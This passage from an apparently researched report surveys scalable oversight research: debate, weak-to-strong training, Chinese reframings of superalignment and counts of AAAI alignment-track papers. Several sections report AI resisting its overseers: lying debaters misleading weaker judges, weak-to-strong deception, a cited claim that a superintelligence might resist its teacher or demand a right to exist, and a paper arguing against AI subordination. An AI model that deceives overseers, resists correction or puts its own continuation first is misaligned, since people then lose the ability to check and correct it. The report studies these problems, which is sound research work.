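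The correlations don't fully support that conclusion, because they are based on how well models answer the questions by themselves. An oversight experiment uses the same questions to test whether a judge who cannot answer them can pick out the right answer with help. The questions have to be hard for that test, so scores on them will naturally track ability. The correlations do support the narrower claim that a higher score on GPQA or QuALITY is no evidence of better oversight unless the experiment includes a supervisor weaker than the model.

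### One question, two kinds of debate

Multi-agent debate usually has no such supervisor. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, illustrate it with a problem about counting the gems in a treasure chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies.

Two copies of ChatGPT first answer separately. One tries values for the number of rubies and arrives at 225 gems. The other subtracts 35 from 175 to get 140 rubies, doubles that to get 280 emeralds, and gives the correct total of 595. Each copy then reads the other's solution and answers again. The first accepts 140 rubies but counts only 245 emeralds, for a total of 560, while the second stays at 595. After one more exchange, both answer 595.

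In an oversight debate, the same question would need a judge who cannot do the whole calculation. Suppose one debater argues for 595 and the other for 560, and the judge can do only one step of arithmetic. The debaters agree on the number of diamonds and rubies, so the first debater points to the emeralds. The judge doubles 140, gets 280 and rules for 595. As in the prime-number example of Irving and colleagues, the debate has narrowed the dispute to one step that the judge can check.

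In an oversight debate, either side could win by exposing a mistake they had both made. But if both copies of ChatGPT had settled on 560, the multi-agent debate would have ended there. Du and colleagues report cases like this, in which the models agreed on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it.

A second early version looks more like the original because it has a judge. Researchers at Tsinghua University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Tencent AI Lab described it in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023). Two debaters speak in turn, and the second is instructed to disagree with the first. A judge model ends the debate once it accepts an answer as correct.

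One of their examples is a circle that rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. The small circle turns four times rather than the tempting three, because the trip around the large circle adds a turn. In the debate, one side said three, the other pointed out the extra turn, and the judge correctly chose four. On 200 trick questions of this sort, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 from 26.0% to 37.0%, while a vote among several answers from the same model reached 29.5%.

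The judge was normally the same model as the debaters, but one experiment used a weaker judge. Human raters scored Chinese-to-English translations from 1 to 5. The translations scored 3.69 when GPT-3.5 served as both debaters and the judge, and 3.47 when Vicuna-13b, a weaker open model, was the judge instead. Without debate, GPT-3.5 scored about 3.42 and Vicuna about 3.11, averaging the paper's results over all the test sentences.

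For someone who wants good translations, the result suggests that a weak judge wastes most of the benefit of debate, but an oversight researcher would see that the judge improved from 3.11 to 3.47 with help from stronger debaters, although it would have done nearly as well by accepting GPT-3.5's first translation. The researchers focused on translation and concluded that the quality of the debaters matters more than the choice of judge. They also found that judges favored the debater that ran on the same model as themselves. One of their two suggested remedies was to use a single model in every role, which would remove the gap in ability that oversight research studies.

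### Where multi-agent debate came from

Multi-agent debate is an example of spread only if it came from the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues, and its two founding papers give other origins. Du and colleagues, at MIT and Google Brain, name Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* as their inspiration. They compare their method to solving a problem in two ways, or to checking a biography against several sources. They cite the 2018 paper only in their review of related work, where they call it the most similar to theirs but distinguish it from their own because it has people judge the debates.

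The Tencent paper does not cite Irving and colleagues. It starts from self-reflection, a technique in which a model criticizes and revises its own answer. The researchers noticed that a model already confident in a wrong answer rarely produces new ideas this way, so they added an opponent to force it to. They describe the work of Du and colleagues as concurrent.

The debate methods in both papers appear to be separate inventions, though authors do not always record what influenced them. A count of Chinese papers on "debate" would therefore overstate how far oversight debate has spread. Multi-agent debate is also weaker support for the second view than it first appears, because these researchers had never taken up the safety problem and so did not leave it behind.

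Later papers blur the difference. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), which is about combining several answers from one model, has a section on multi-agent debate that includes an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which strong models argue before a weaker judge. A paper on recommendation systems, *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025), cites Irving and colleagues when discussing how to improve reasoning and factual accuracy. Its sentence about them is almost the same as one in Du and colleagues' paper, so the citation probably came from there, which makes it poor evidence of interest in oversight.

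### Debate against a simple vote

Researchers have judged multi-agent debate mainly by its accuracy. The first results looked strong, but later tests have been unfavorable. In the early work, Du and colleagues used three agents and two rounds of debate to raise ChatGPT's accuracy on arithmetic from 67.0% to 81.8%, while a majority vote among the agents reached only 69.0%. On grade-school math problems, a single agent scored 77.0%, a vote 81.0% and debate 85.0%. Each test had 100 questions, so debate's lead over voting on the grade-school problems is within the margin of error.

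The comparison also favored debate because every agent answers again in each round, which uses more computing power. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) points out that neither founding paper controlled for this. Du and colleagues also left voting out of their tests of factual knowledge because the answers were hard to compare. That is true of the biographies, but one of the tests was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which votes are easy to count.

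Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the two effects in *Debate or Vote*. At the University of Wisconsin–Madison, they gave five copies of a model the same questions from seven benchmarks. They either took a vote on the first answers or let the copies debate for two, three or five rounds before voting. They tried three debate formats, in which the copies saw all the other answers, saw only some of them, or worked through a central agent. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

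| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Best of nine debate settings | 73.8 | 69.9 |
| Vote with no debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |

Debate usually beat a single agent, but voting alone did better. With Qwen, voting's lead depended heavily on arithmetic, where it scored 99.0% and the best debate setting scored 76.0%. Without arithmetic, the two were practically level, at 73.2% and 73.4%. With Llama, voting led with or without arithmetic. Longer debates did not help much, and in two of the three formats, average accuracy fell with each increase in the number of rounds.

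Choi and colleagues also offered a mathematical explanation. In their model, each agent gives every possible answer a weight, and the probability that it will choose an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent updates the weights:

new weight of an answer = old weight + number of agents it saw give that answer

Suppose five agents all start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three will give the right answer and two the wrong one. Each agent adds these counts to its weights, which become 9 and 6, so the share of the right answer is still 60%. A particular debate can move the agents toward the truth or away from it, but their expected belief doesn't change. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

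Voting, on the other hand, can turn a small advantage in accuracy into a larger one. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 68% of the time. With enough agents, the majority is almost certain to be right if the right answer is the most likely one.

The proof assumes that agents count each other's answers and ignore the reasons for them. In the treasure chest example, the first copy of ChatGPT changed its answer at least partly because it had read a better calculation. If models always responded to reasons in this way, the theorem would not apply to them, but the experimental results suggest that they often do little more than follow the majority. Choi and colleagues improved debate by giving correct answers more influence than wrong ones, which the theory predicts will help.

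Other tests that give both sides the same computing budget mostly agree. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), debate among small models beat a single agent by 3.3 percentage points on grade-school math and 6.6 points on MMLU. A vote among nine separate answers matched debate on both and beat it by 2.3 points on a test of common sense. Debate also processed 3.4 times as many tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, because the agents had to reread each other's answers. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents that revised their answers alone did as well as debating agents or better on a hard version of MMLU, for all three models.

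There are exceptions. *MADIAVE* (2025) used GPT-4o to infer facts missing from product listings. With ten model calls in each case, debate was right 87.91% of the time and voting 86.69%. Debates also correct mistakes. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models.

These tests address how to get the most accurate answer from a fixed amount of computing power, so they are not evidence for or against debate as a method of oversight. If copies of a model share a false belief or a reason to mislead, they will vote the same way, and a vote among them gives a human supervisor no protection.

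### Weak-to-strong training as a way to save money

The case is stronger for weak-to-strong training, because the work below is clearly linked to Burns and colleagues. It either builds openly on their research or takes its title from their term. Even Yang and colleagues, in their study of weak-to-strong deception, treat this work as a separate branch, listing four papers from 2024 that apply the idea "to enhance the LLM performance".

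One of the first follow-ups to Burns and colleagues' paper came about two months later, from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab and the University of Sydney. In *Vision Superalignment*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe superalignment as a way to maximize what superhuman models learn from people. They applied weak-to-strong training to image recognition and measured accuracy on standard benchmarks. They also adapted Burns and colleagues' confidence loss to set the balance between the teacher's label and the student's own prediction separately for each image, rather than using a fixed balance.

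On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs, the weak teacher was right 80.36% of the time. The stronger student reached 83.53% when it trained on the true labels and 83.86% when it also had the teacher's predictions. With the teacher's predictions alone, it reached 82.51%, a respectable PGR of about 68%. But the result emphasized in the abstract, that the method beats ordinary training on complete datasets, holds only when the true labels are available, and a supervisor who has the right label for every image has no oversight problem to solve.

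Three later methods train a small model and then pass on to a large one what the small model learned. All three compare the small model before and after its training:

score of a text = log(probability after training) − log(probability before training)

A passage scores log 2 if training doubles the probability the small model gives it, and −log 2 if training halves it. The score therefore reflects how training changed that probability, not how high it was before.

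In *Weak-to-Strong Search*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the score to steer a large model without changing it. The large model writes several possible continuations of its answer, each a few words long. The method keeps those with the highest scores and repeats until the answer is complete. The researchers, all at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, present this first as an alternative to fine-tuning a large model that takes less computation, and second as an instance of weak-to-strong generalization. They measured how often another model preferred the answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo, correcting for length. Steering raised this win rate from 34.4% to 37.9% for Llama 3 70B. The small models that steered it had win rates of only about 10%.

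*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) used the same comparison to produce training data. The work came from the University of Science and Technology of China, Tsinghua University, Zhongguancun Academy and two universities in Singapore. A small model wrote answers that its training had made more likely. A larger model then trained on those answers and afterward learned to prefer them to its own. On two benchmarks of chat quality, the gain over the untrained model averaged about 16.5%. The paper presents the approach as a way to build more capable systems, calling it "a promising pathway toward AGI" (artificial general intelligence). OpenAI's team had originally proposed weak-to-strong training as a way to keep such systems under control.

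Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), at Tsinghua, Peking University and ByteDance's research group Seed, state the economic motive most clearly in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*. Developers improve a model's reasoning by having it attempt many problems and rewarding correct answers, which gets more expensive as the model grows. Feng and colleagues wanted to run this process once on a small model and reuse the result.

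Copying the small model does not work if the large one is already better. On AIME 2024, a difficult high school math competition, a student model with 7 billion parameters scored 56.7% and its small teacher scored 51.3%. Learning to imitate the teacher lowered the student's result to about 50%. The student reached 63.1% when it instead wrote its own solutions and received the before-and-after score as a reward.

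The mathematics explains why. Under a common form of reinforcement learning that penalizes a model for moving far from its starting point, the best possible outcome satisfies

log(probability after ÷ probability before) = reward ÷ β − a constant for each question

where β sets the size of the penalty. The score therefore ranks the possible answers to a question in the same order as the original reward did. The large model receives the reward without the small model's limited ability.

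Their main result is for a different student, Qwen3-1.7B, which improved from 48.3% to 58.3% in about four hours on eight graphics processors, not counting the time spent training the small teacher. Another group had needed 32 processors for at least a week to reach a similar score by training the model directly. The researchers were short of computing power, but they had no difficulty judging answers to the math problems, because a computer could check them. They could have given the same reward to the larger model by using more computing power.

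Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, adapted the measure of success itself. The team came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. They trained strong models on written solutions from weaker ones and replaced PGR with "reasoning gap recovered":

(student − weak teacher) ÷ (student trained by reinforcement learning − weak teacher)

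The new measure's ceiling is the resource-intensive method that the researchers hope to replace, whereas PGR's is a model trained on correct answers. The new measure therefore shows how much of the original method's benefit a method that needs fewer resources keeps.

The abstract reports that the method recovers close to 94% of the gains from reinforcement learning. On a set of competition math problems, the weak teacher scored 59.0%, the student 79.0%, and the same student with reinforcement learning 80.2%, so the method recovered 20.0 of the 21.2 points, or 94%. For this result, Yuan and colleagues kept only the solutions that ended in the correct answer. When they kept all the solutions, the student scored 71.2% and recovered 58%. The best figure therefore depends on someone knowing the right answers, which a supervisor of superhuman AI could not count on.

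A paper from Shanghai is harder to classify. Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, open with the difficulty of supervising models that exceed human ability, and they give the strong model no correct answers. They worked at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Their method has two stages:

1. The weak model solves a set of math problems, and the strong model solves the same ones after seeing a few of the weak model's solutions. The strong model then trains only on problems where the two final answers agree.
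2. The strong model learns to prefer solutions it is confident in to the weak model's conflicting ones.

In one problem, Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The weak model answered 15 because it overlooked the word "twice". The strong model reached 25 in two ways, so it could learn from the weak model's mistake.

With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model supervising the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the first stage of training raised accuracy on grade-school math 26.99 percentage points above plain training on the weaker model's labels. The second stage added another 8.49 points. The researchers measured success by accuracy, and they hope the approach will help solve open problems in mathematics and physics. But they kept the condition that makes this an oversight problem, a supervisor weaker than the model it trains. They also showed that plain weak-to-strong training,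 which works fairly well for classification, falls short on problems that take several steps of reasoning.

### The measure came from OpenAI

These papers may have changed less than the second view implies. The paper by Burns and colleagues is subtitled *Eliciting Strong Capabilities With Weak Supervision*, and PGR measures recovered capability. Its appendix also applied the method to ImageNet before Guo and colleagues did. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) describes the aim of weak-to-strong generalization as having a weaker supervisor continuously optimize a stronger model, and a reader could reasonably take that description from the original paper. If a focus on performance displaced the safety problem, that may have begun at OpenAI.

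OpenAI's team had a safety reason for measuring capability. A model that can tell whether its own code is dangerous is useful to a supervisor only if training can get it to apply that knowledge. The experiments use accuracy on questions with known answers as a proxy for whether training can do this, and the proxy works only if the strong model trains without those answers. This condition distinguishes the papers better than their introductions do. Yang, Ma and Liu kept it, but the main results of Guo and colleagues and of Yuan and colleagues depend on dropping it.

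The change has also happened outside China. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) introduces superalignment as the problem that human data could limit models to human-level ability. Most of the team worked at the University of Michigan. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2024), from Macquarie University in Australia, uses the same vocabulary for a method in which a strong model improves a weaker one.

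Research aimed at performance can still produce results that matter for oversight. Somerstep and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, training on weak labels leaves an error that no amount of data removes. The same is true if the strong model first corrects the labels with its own knowledge, as in the method from Shanghai. Somerstep and colleagues also describe a procedure that avoids the error, but say it may not be practical for real language models. The limit would apply to a human supervisor as well as to a company trying to save on labels.

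The method of Feng and colleagues could also serve both purposes. A supervisor weaker than an AI system wants to pass on a judgment about what is good without a lack of skill, and Feng and colleagues' results suggest this is possible. People could train a small model whose behavior they can check, then transfer the change to a larger one. The transfer would also carry over any mistakes in the reward. To learn how a stronger model acts on those mistakes, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with a reward that is sometimes wrong.

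## The view that Chinese researchers restated the problem in their own terms

For OpenAI, superalignment meant getting AI systems much smarter than humans to follow human intent. Three research groups in China kept the problem but changed the goal. A group in Beijing wants humans and AI to adapt to each other. The Shanghai AI Laboratory wants safety to advance as fast as capability. Microsoft Research Asia wants systems to be both competent and in line with human values. All three worry that people will lose the ability to supervise AI, but they disagree about who the supervisor is and what counts as failure.

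### Values that humans and AI shape together

The Beijing proposal departs furthest from the original. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) start from OpenAI's question and agree that RLHF will fail once people cannot judge a system's work, but they reject the usual answers. They cite the deception study from Renmin University and Tencent against weak-to-strong training. They add that weak-to-strong experiments assume the strong model will keep learning from its teacher, while a real superintelligence might resist or see no reason to continue. They also object that in debate and related methods all the guidance comes from the human side, so the system never recognizes the values as its own.

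Their alternative combines external oversight with what they call intrinsic alignment. In external oversight, automated tools test a system's values and explain where they differ from human values, so that people can correct the differences. People set the red lines and keep the "ultimate decision".

For the intrinsic part, developers would build a system that cares about others. It would first need a sense of itself and of the effects of its actions. It could then develop theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe and want, and after that empathy. Zeng and colleagues take this sequence from an account of how morality evolved in mammals, beginning with care for offspring. They also draw on the Ming-dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming. Before training, they write, an AI system contains neither good nor evil, and human data gives it both. Human feedback is supposed to teach it the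 difference, but in their view it cannot know the difference without understanding, which requires a self.

They want both parts because theory of mind is useful for deception as well as for kindness. They also want developers to start early, while people can still control AI.

Zeng and colleagues depart from the original problem at the last stage. They see no reason why a superintelligence would keep to conventional human values, and they expect it to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. Humans would therefore have to revise their own values together with it. At first a person with automated tools supervises the system, and later its own conscience does too. Either the AI or humans can cause a failure, and humans can do so by not adapting.

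Zeng and colleagues still worry about deceptive systems that outgrow their supervisors, but their co-alignment proposal gives up the fixed standard that oversight research relies on. In an oversight debate, a judge who accepts a clever false argument has made a mistake. Under co-alignment, people's values could change after years of contact with a persuasive system, and Zeng and colleagues offer no test for whether that change is moral progress or manipulation. They also don't explain how people can keep the final decision if humans and AI design the values together and then disagree.

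The paper is mainly a roadmap. As evidence, Zeng and colleagues cite two earlier studies from their circle, in which agents with simulated empathy put others' interests before their own in dilemmas. Such experiments can show that an agent behaves altruistically when the researchers know what altruism requires, but not whether a weaker supervisor could tell real concern from a display of it. Some of the same researchers have since worked on the external part in *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation of frontier risks.

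### Safety and capability at the same pace

Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed the "AI-45° Law" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2024. According to Barchart's *Closure Ceremony of WAIC 2024*, he blamed the slow progress of safety on large differences in talent, commercial drive and computing power. The written version, *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), appeared that December. It describes a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other. Ideally both improve at the same rate, which gives a line at 45 degrees, but some deviation is acceptable.

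The dangerous region lies below the line, where capability is high and safety is low. Yang, Lu and colleagues place five "red lines" there, taken from the International Dialogues on AI Safety: autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. A "yellow line" gives early warning, and systems that cross it need stricter checks. They describe the yellow line as an extension of existing safeguards such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy.

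Scalable oversight appears in their scheme as one technique among many. They sort safety methods into three layers modeled on Judea Pearl's ladder of causation:

- In the bottom layer, developers fit a model to human values with good examples, or remove the influence of bad data.
- In the middle layer, people or other models intervene and give feedback. Scalable oversight belongs here, with citations to Bowman and colleagues and to Burns and colleagues.
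- In the top layer, the system reflects on its own choices and on what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

As systems become more autonomous, the scheme relies more on the top layer, so supervision moves from outside the system to inside it. The scheme defines failure as imbalance. *R²AI* (2025), a later paper that builds on the law, warns that staying below the line risks catastrophic misalignment and that rising above it may stall innovation unnecessarily. The Shanghai version thus keeps the concern with catastrophic risks but treats the question of how a weaker judge can supervise a stronger system as a detail.

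A 45-degree line also needs a common scale for safety and capability, and Yang, Lu and colleagues define none. They left empirical tests to future work, and the laboratory's first large experiment shows why the missing scale matters. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes further training of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that handles text and images. Scores rose by an average of 46.54% on safety benchmarks and 13.45% on seven general ones. The laboratory concluded that the model had achieved the law, but a direct plot of these two gains rises at about 74 degrees. A steep line may be reasonable for a model whose safety has to catch up. However, the angle depends on how the axes are scaled, so any two rising scores can be plotted as a 45-degree line.

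The supervisor in this experiment was a set of models that scored answers during training. The one for safety had 7 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as the model it helped to train. The difference in size looks like weak-to-strong supervision, but the small model had learned from answers that people had carefully labeled, and it was the better judge for much of the task. On the laboratory's own test, it judged 85.7% of answers correctly, compared with 71.7% for the untrained 72-billion-parameter model. It also did better on two of four public benchmarks.

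People could also recognize the failures that the training was meant to prevent. In one example, a user sends a picture of someone snowboarding in a city and asks how to improve their balance. The trained model gives advice and warns about the risks of urban snowboarding. This may be a better answer, but an ordinary reader can see why. The example therefore fits Burns and colleagues' earlier warning that alignment research often favors usefulness today over similarity to the future problem.

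The law has continued to guide experiments, including the laboratory's *Safin-1* (2026), which tries to build safety into a model's memory. The model saves snapshots of its internal state as it processes text, and a router selects which ones to use for each token. The researchers added a learned "Safety State" to these snapshots and left the rest of the model unchanged. This addition reduced the average success rate of jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers, by 42.3% in a 4-billion-parameter model and 52.3% in a 35-billion-parameter one. The laboratory calls this "Safety from Within", but the Safety State is detachable, so anyone with full access to the model could remove it.

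### Doing what it is told and what it ought to do

The Microsoft papers stay closest to the original problem. The current version of the survey *The Road to Artificial SuperIntelligence* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) traces superalignment back to scalable oversight. The position paper *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2025) divides alignment into competence, meaning that the system does what it is instructed to do, and conformity, meaning that it does what it ought to do.

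They also separate a model's capacity, the knowledge and skills it has absorbed, from its capability, how well it acts. Language models can often recognize harmful content, for example, and still produce it. Superalignment means closing this gap in a system that knows far more than any human:

gap = | AI's lead over people in capability − AI's lead over people in capacity |

Suppose a system leads by 10 in capacity but only 4 in capability, on comparable scales. Training should reduce this gap of 6 to zero without adding knowledge, which resembles the idea behind weak-to-strong training.

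The definition has a weakness, because one measure of utility covers both competence and conformity. Unless conformity has overriding weight, great competence could make up for bad values. Kim, Yi and colleagues themselves warn of a system that is far more competent than people but does not share their values, and that turns on them once it is powerful enough. They therefore propose to alternate the two kinds of training over a series of increasingly capable models:

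1. Train the next model on a somewhat harder task, with correct answers where people have them and answers from the previous round where they don't.
2. Test it in real or experimental settings to find situations in which it is dangerous. People and the earlier models work out the safe behavior.
3. Train the model on that behavior.
4. Measure the result and adjust the size of the next step.

In this restatement, the supervisor is a chain of earlier models, along with people for as long as they can contribute. A model fails if it cannot use what it knows or uses it badly. The restatement keeps nearly all of the original problem but makes competence a goal in its own right.

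The procedure remains a concept, and most of the paper's experiments examine the methods it is meant to improve on. One experiment is an oversight debate on questions from QuALITY and GPQA, with language models in all three roles. The table shows five of the combinations.

| Honest debater | Lying debater | Judge | Judge's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 62.2 |
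| GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | 60.3 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 67.5 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 69.1 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | 74.4 |

Kim, Yi and colleagues conclude that a stronger liar can mislead the judge and that a stronger judge matters more than a stronger debater. Their figures support the first claim. Replacing GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4o as the liar lowered accuracy by 1.9 points when GPT-4 Turbo filled the other two roles and by 5.3 points when GPT-4o filled them. The second claim has weaker support. Starting with GPT-4 Turbo in all three roles, switching the honest debater to GPT-4o raised accuracy by 5.3 points, and then switching the judge too raised it by another 6.9.

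In another experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on reading questions after reversing some of the answers. When they reversed every answer, the model learned the wrong answers perfectly and did badly on new questions. Smaller models had more trouble learning the wrong answers. This supports the concern that strong students may copy a weak teacher's mistakes, although a real weak teacher would be wrong only some of the time.

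### How translation changes the picture

Chinese has one term, 人工智能安全, for both AI safety and AI security. As Concordia AI explains in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), English speakers use "safety" for harm AI systems may cause and "security" for attacks on those systems. Concordia translates the term as "AI safety/security" where the meaning is ambiguous.

人工智能安全 can be translated as "AI safety" or "AI security", and it fits two works in Concordia's report. Researchers at Peking University and Tencent's WeChat AI studied backdoor attacks on AI agents, in which an attacker plants a hidden trigger for bad behavior. A group at Tianjin University built OpenEval, which tests language models for signs of power-seeking, among other things. If a translator writes "AI safety" for both, they appear to address the same problem, although the first is about an attacker and the second is about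 the model itself. If the translator writes "AI security" for both, a reader interested in loss of control may overlook OpenEval.

"Controllable" is a standard term in Chinese official language. LINE Today used "reliable, inherently controllable" in its coverage of the 2024 conference in Shanghai. Zeng and colleagues also want AI to be "safe, controllable", and *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* asks how to keep a superhuman model "controllable, safe". An English reader might take the word as a reference to technical research on containing AI that may be hostile, but it may only be the usual formula, so a paper's methods are better evidence of what it is about than its wording.

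The Chinese term for superalignment, 超级对齐, literally means "super alignment" and, like the English word, leaves open whether "super" describes the AI or the alignment. "Oversight" is also ambiguous. The newsletter *AI Safety in China* uses it to mean government regulation when it refers to an "AI safety oversight provision" from the Third Plenum, a 2024 meeting of the Communist Party's leadership. A keyword search would return this alongside papers on supervising models.

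Meanings can also shift without any translation. Kim, Yi and colleagues credit OpenAI with defining superalignment as "supervising, controlling, and governing" superintelligent systems. OpenAI's announcement does not contain this phrase, but *What is superalignment?*, an explainer by Jonker and McGrath on IBM's website, opens with almost the same words. The change is significant because OpenAI had named new institutions for governance as a separate need, whereas the December 2024 version of the Microsoft survey made "robust governance" one of the two goals of superalignment itself.

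### Similar changes outside China

The argument that alignment has to account for changing values also appears outside China, which is some evidence that these restatements did not come from a Chinese way of thinking. Mai, Kaczér and colleagues make it in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*. Unlike Zeng and colleagues, they keep human guidance at the center. They would train a superhuman model to split complex tasks into parts that people can still guide, and they hope that if the parts are aligned, the whole will be too. They call for experiments to measure whether this happens.

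The idea of mutual alignment does not depend on Chinese philosophy either. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) draws on the history of American slavery to argue for a definition of alignment that does not require AI to be completely subordinate. It compares the demand for obedient AI to a nineteenth-century doctor's diagnosis that enslaved people who tried to escape had a mental disorder.

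Others have made arguments similar to the 45° Law. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites Amodei's argument that slowing the growth of capabilities could give researchers another year or two for alignment, interpretability and testing. The paper models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Extra time helps only if safety researchers use it to make systems safer, and nobody knows how productive their research is. The Shanghai proposal faces the same uncertainty, since a laboratory cannot keep safety level with capability just by spending more on safety.

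The Microsoft papers are only partly Chinese. Their lead author, HyunJin Kim, works at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, and the position paper has co-authors at Stanford and the University of Chicago. The papers present the division into competence and conformity as current practice and cite Burns and colleagues for it.

Researchers in China can work on both the old problem and a new one. Yang Yaodong of Peking University co-wrote the paper by Zeng and colleagues, which finds "fundamental flaws" in scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization. He has also worked on weak-to-strong correction, in which a small model learns to correct a larger one's answers. *The State of AI Safety in China* lists that work among the country's "preliminary attempts towards scalable oversight".

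## How much was published, where and by whom

The three proposed explanations for the spread of debate and weak-to-strong training matter only if those methods spread a good deal. Nobody appears to have published a count of scalable oversight papers by country or institution, but two partial sources help. The AAAI conference lists every paper in its AI Alignment track by title and author, so anyone can count the ones about oversight. Concordia AI counts Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI, a much wider subject than oversight.

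### Who opened the AI Alignment track

AAAI ran the track at its meetings in Philadelphia in early 2025 and in Singapore in January 2026. Its *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* for the Philadelphia meeting lists five people under the address for the track's chairs: Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Lindsay Sanneman of MIT, Cem Anil and Joe Benton of Anthropic, and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio of the Mila institute in Montreal. The stated goal was to put alignment "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research".

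On this evidence, the community that began the field opened a venue for itself. Anthropic researchers had written the 2022 paper that gave scalable oversight its usual definition, and two of their colleagues were helping to run a track at a general AI conference. A paper on scalable oversight in that track would therefore show only that the field's founders had another place to publish.

The organizers of the AI Alignment track seem to have renamed an existing track and changed its emphasis. The submission rules in the 2025 call refer to a special track called SRRAI, where the 2026 rules have AIA, for AI Alignment. SRRAI apparently stands for Safe, Robust and Responsible AI, the name of an earlier AAAI track. This would explain why the 2025 papers include several on the mathematical verification of neural networks, an older line of work with little connection to superhuman AI.

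The founders' role in running the track also shrank quickly. AAAI (2025) kept the topics, keywords and review criteria in its call for the Singapore meeting but listed only three chairs. Hadfield-Menell and Sanneman stayed, and Sarath Sreedharan of Colorado State University joined. Bengio and the two Anthropic researchers were no longer listed.

Both calls include "Scalable Oversight" among twelve keywords that authors can choose from. The topic's description covers how to supervise, monitor and control "increasingly capable AI systems", but doesn't mention a supervisor who is less capable than the system. A separate topic, superintelligence, covers systems that may surpass human intelligence in some respects. The organizers thus split the problem defined by Bowman and colleagues between two topics, and a paper on monitoring today's chatbots could correctly use the oversight keyword.

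Reviewers for AAAI's alignment track judge submissions by four criteria: relevance to alignment, engagement with earlier alignment research, novelty, and whether the evaluation proves the method useful for alignment. Authors have to choose between this track and the main conference when they submit, and AAAI does not move papers between them. A researcher who uses debate only to get more accurate answers has little reason to choose the alignment track, and one who does choose it has a strong reason to write an introduction about alignment. The track's papers are therefore poor evidence of how many users of these methods care about safety, but better evidence of how much alignment research is about oversight.

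### Five titles out of 172

The track's printed contents list 66 papers for the Philadelphia meeting (AAAI, 2025) and 106 for the Singapore meeting (AAAI, 2026), counted by hand. The simplest test for whether a paper is about scalable oversight is whether its title contains "debate", "weak-to-strong" or "scalable oversight".

Two titles match in 2025. Lang and colleagues at Alibaba wrote one, on using debate in weak-to-strong training. Li, Miao, Xu and Qian of Wuhan University wrote the other, *Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Three match in 2026. One is the Alibaba group's paper on its selective method. The other two are by a team led by Gabriel Recchia: *FindTheFlaws*, which provides worked answers with marked errors for use in oversight experiments, and *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight*.

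A title search misses papers that address the same problem in other words. Yang Yaodong, whose weak-to-strong correction Concordia listed among China's early attempts at scalable oversight, co-wrote two papers in the 2025 track that the search missed. One of them, *Stream Aligner*, may well belong in the count. A generous count could also include a 2025 paper on keeping models faithful when someone argues against them, and two 2026 papers, one on models that prefer their own writing and one on several models that interact to calibrate their confidence. Some of these probably do not belong, but counting them all gives a rough upper figure.

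| | 2025 | 2026 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in the track | 66 | 106 | 172 |
| Matching titles | 2 (3.0%) | 3 (2.8%) | 5 (2.9%) |
| Generous count | 4 (6.1%) | 5 (4.7%) | 9 (5.2%) |

By either count, scalable oversight is a small part of the track, and its share did not grow. Most papers are about other subjects, such as jailbreaks, training on human preferences, hidden triggers planted in models, and bias. The reviewers seem to have read "relevance to alignment" broadly, since the 2026 list includes a benchmark for essay writing in Chinese and a system for diagnosing melanoma.

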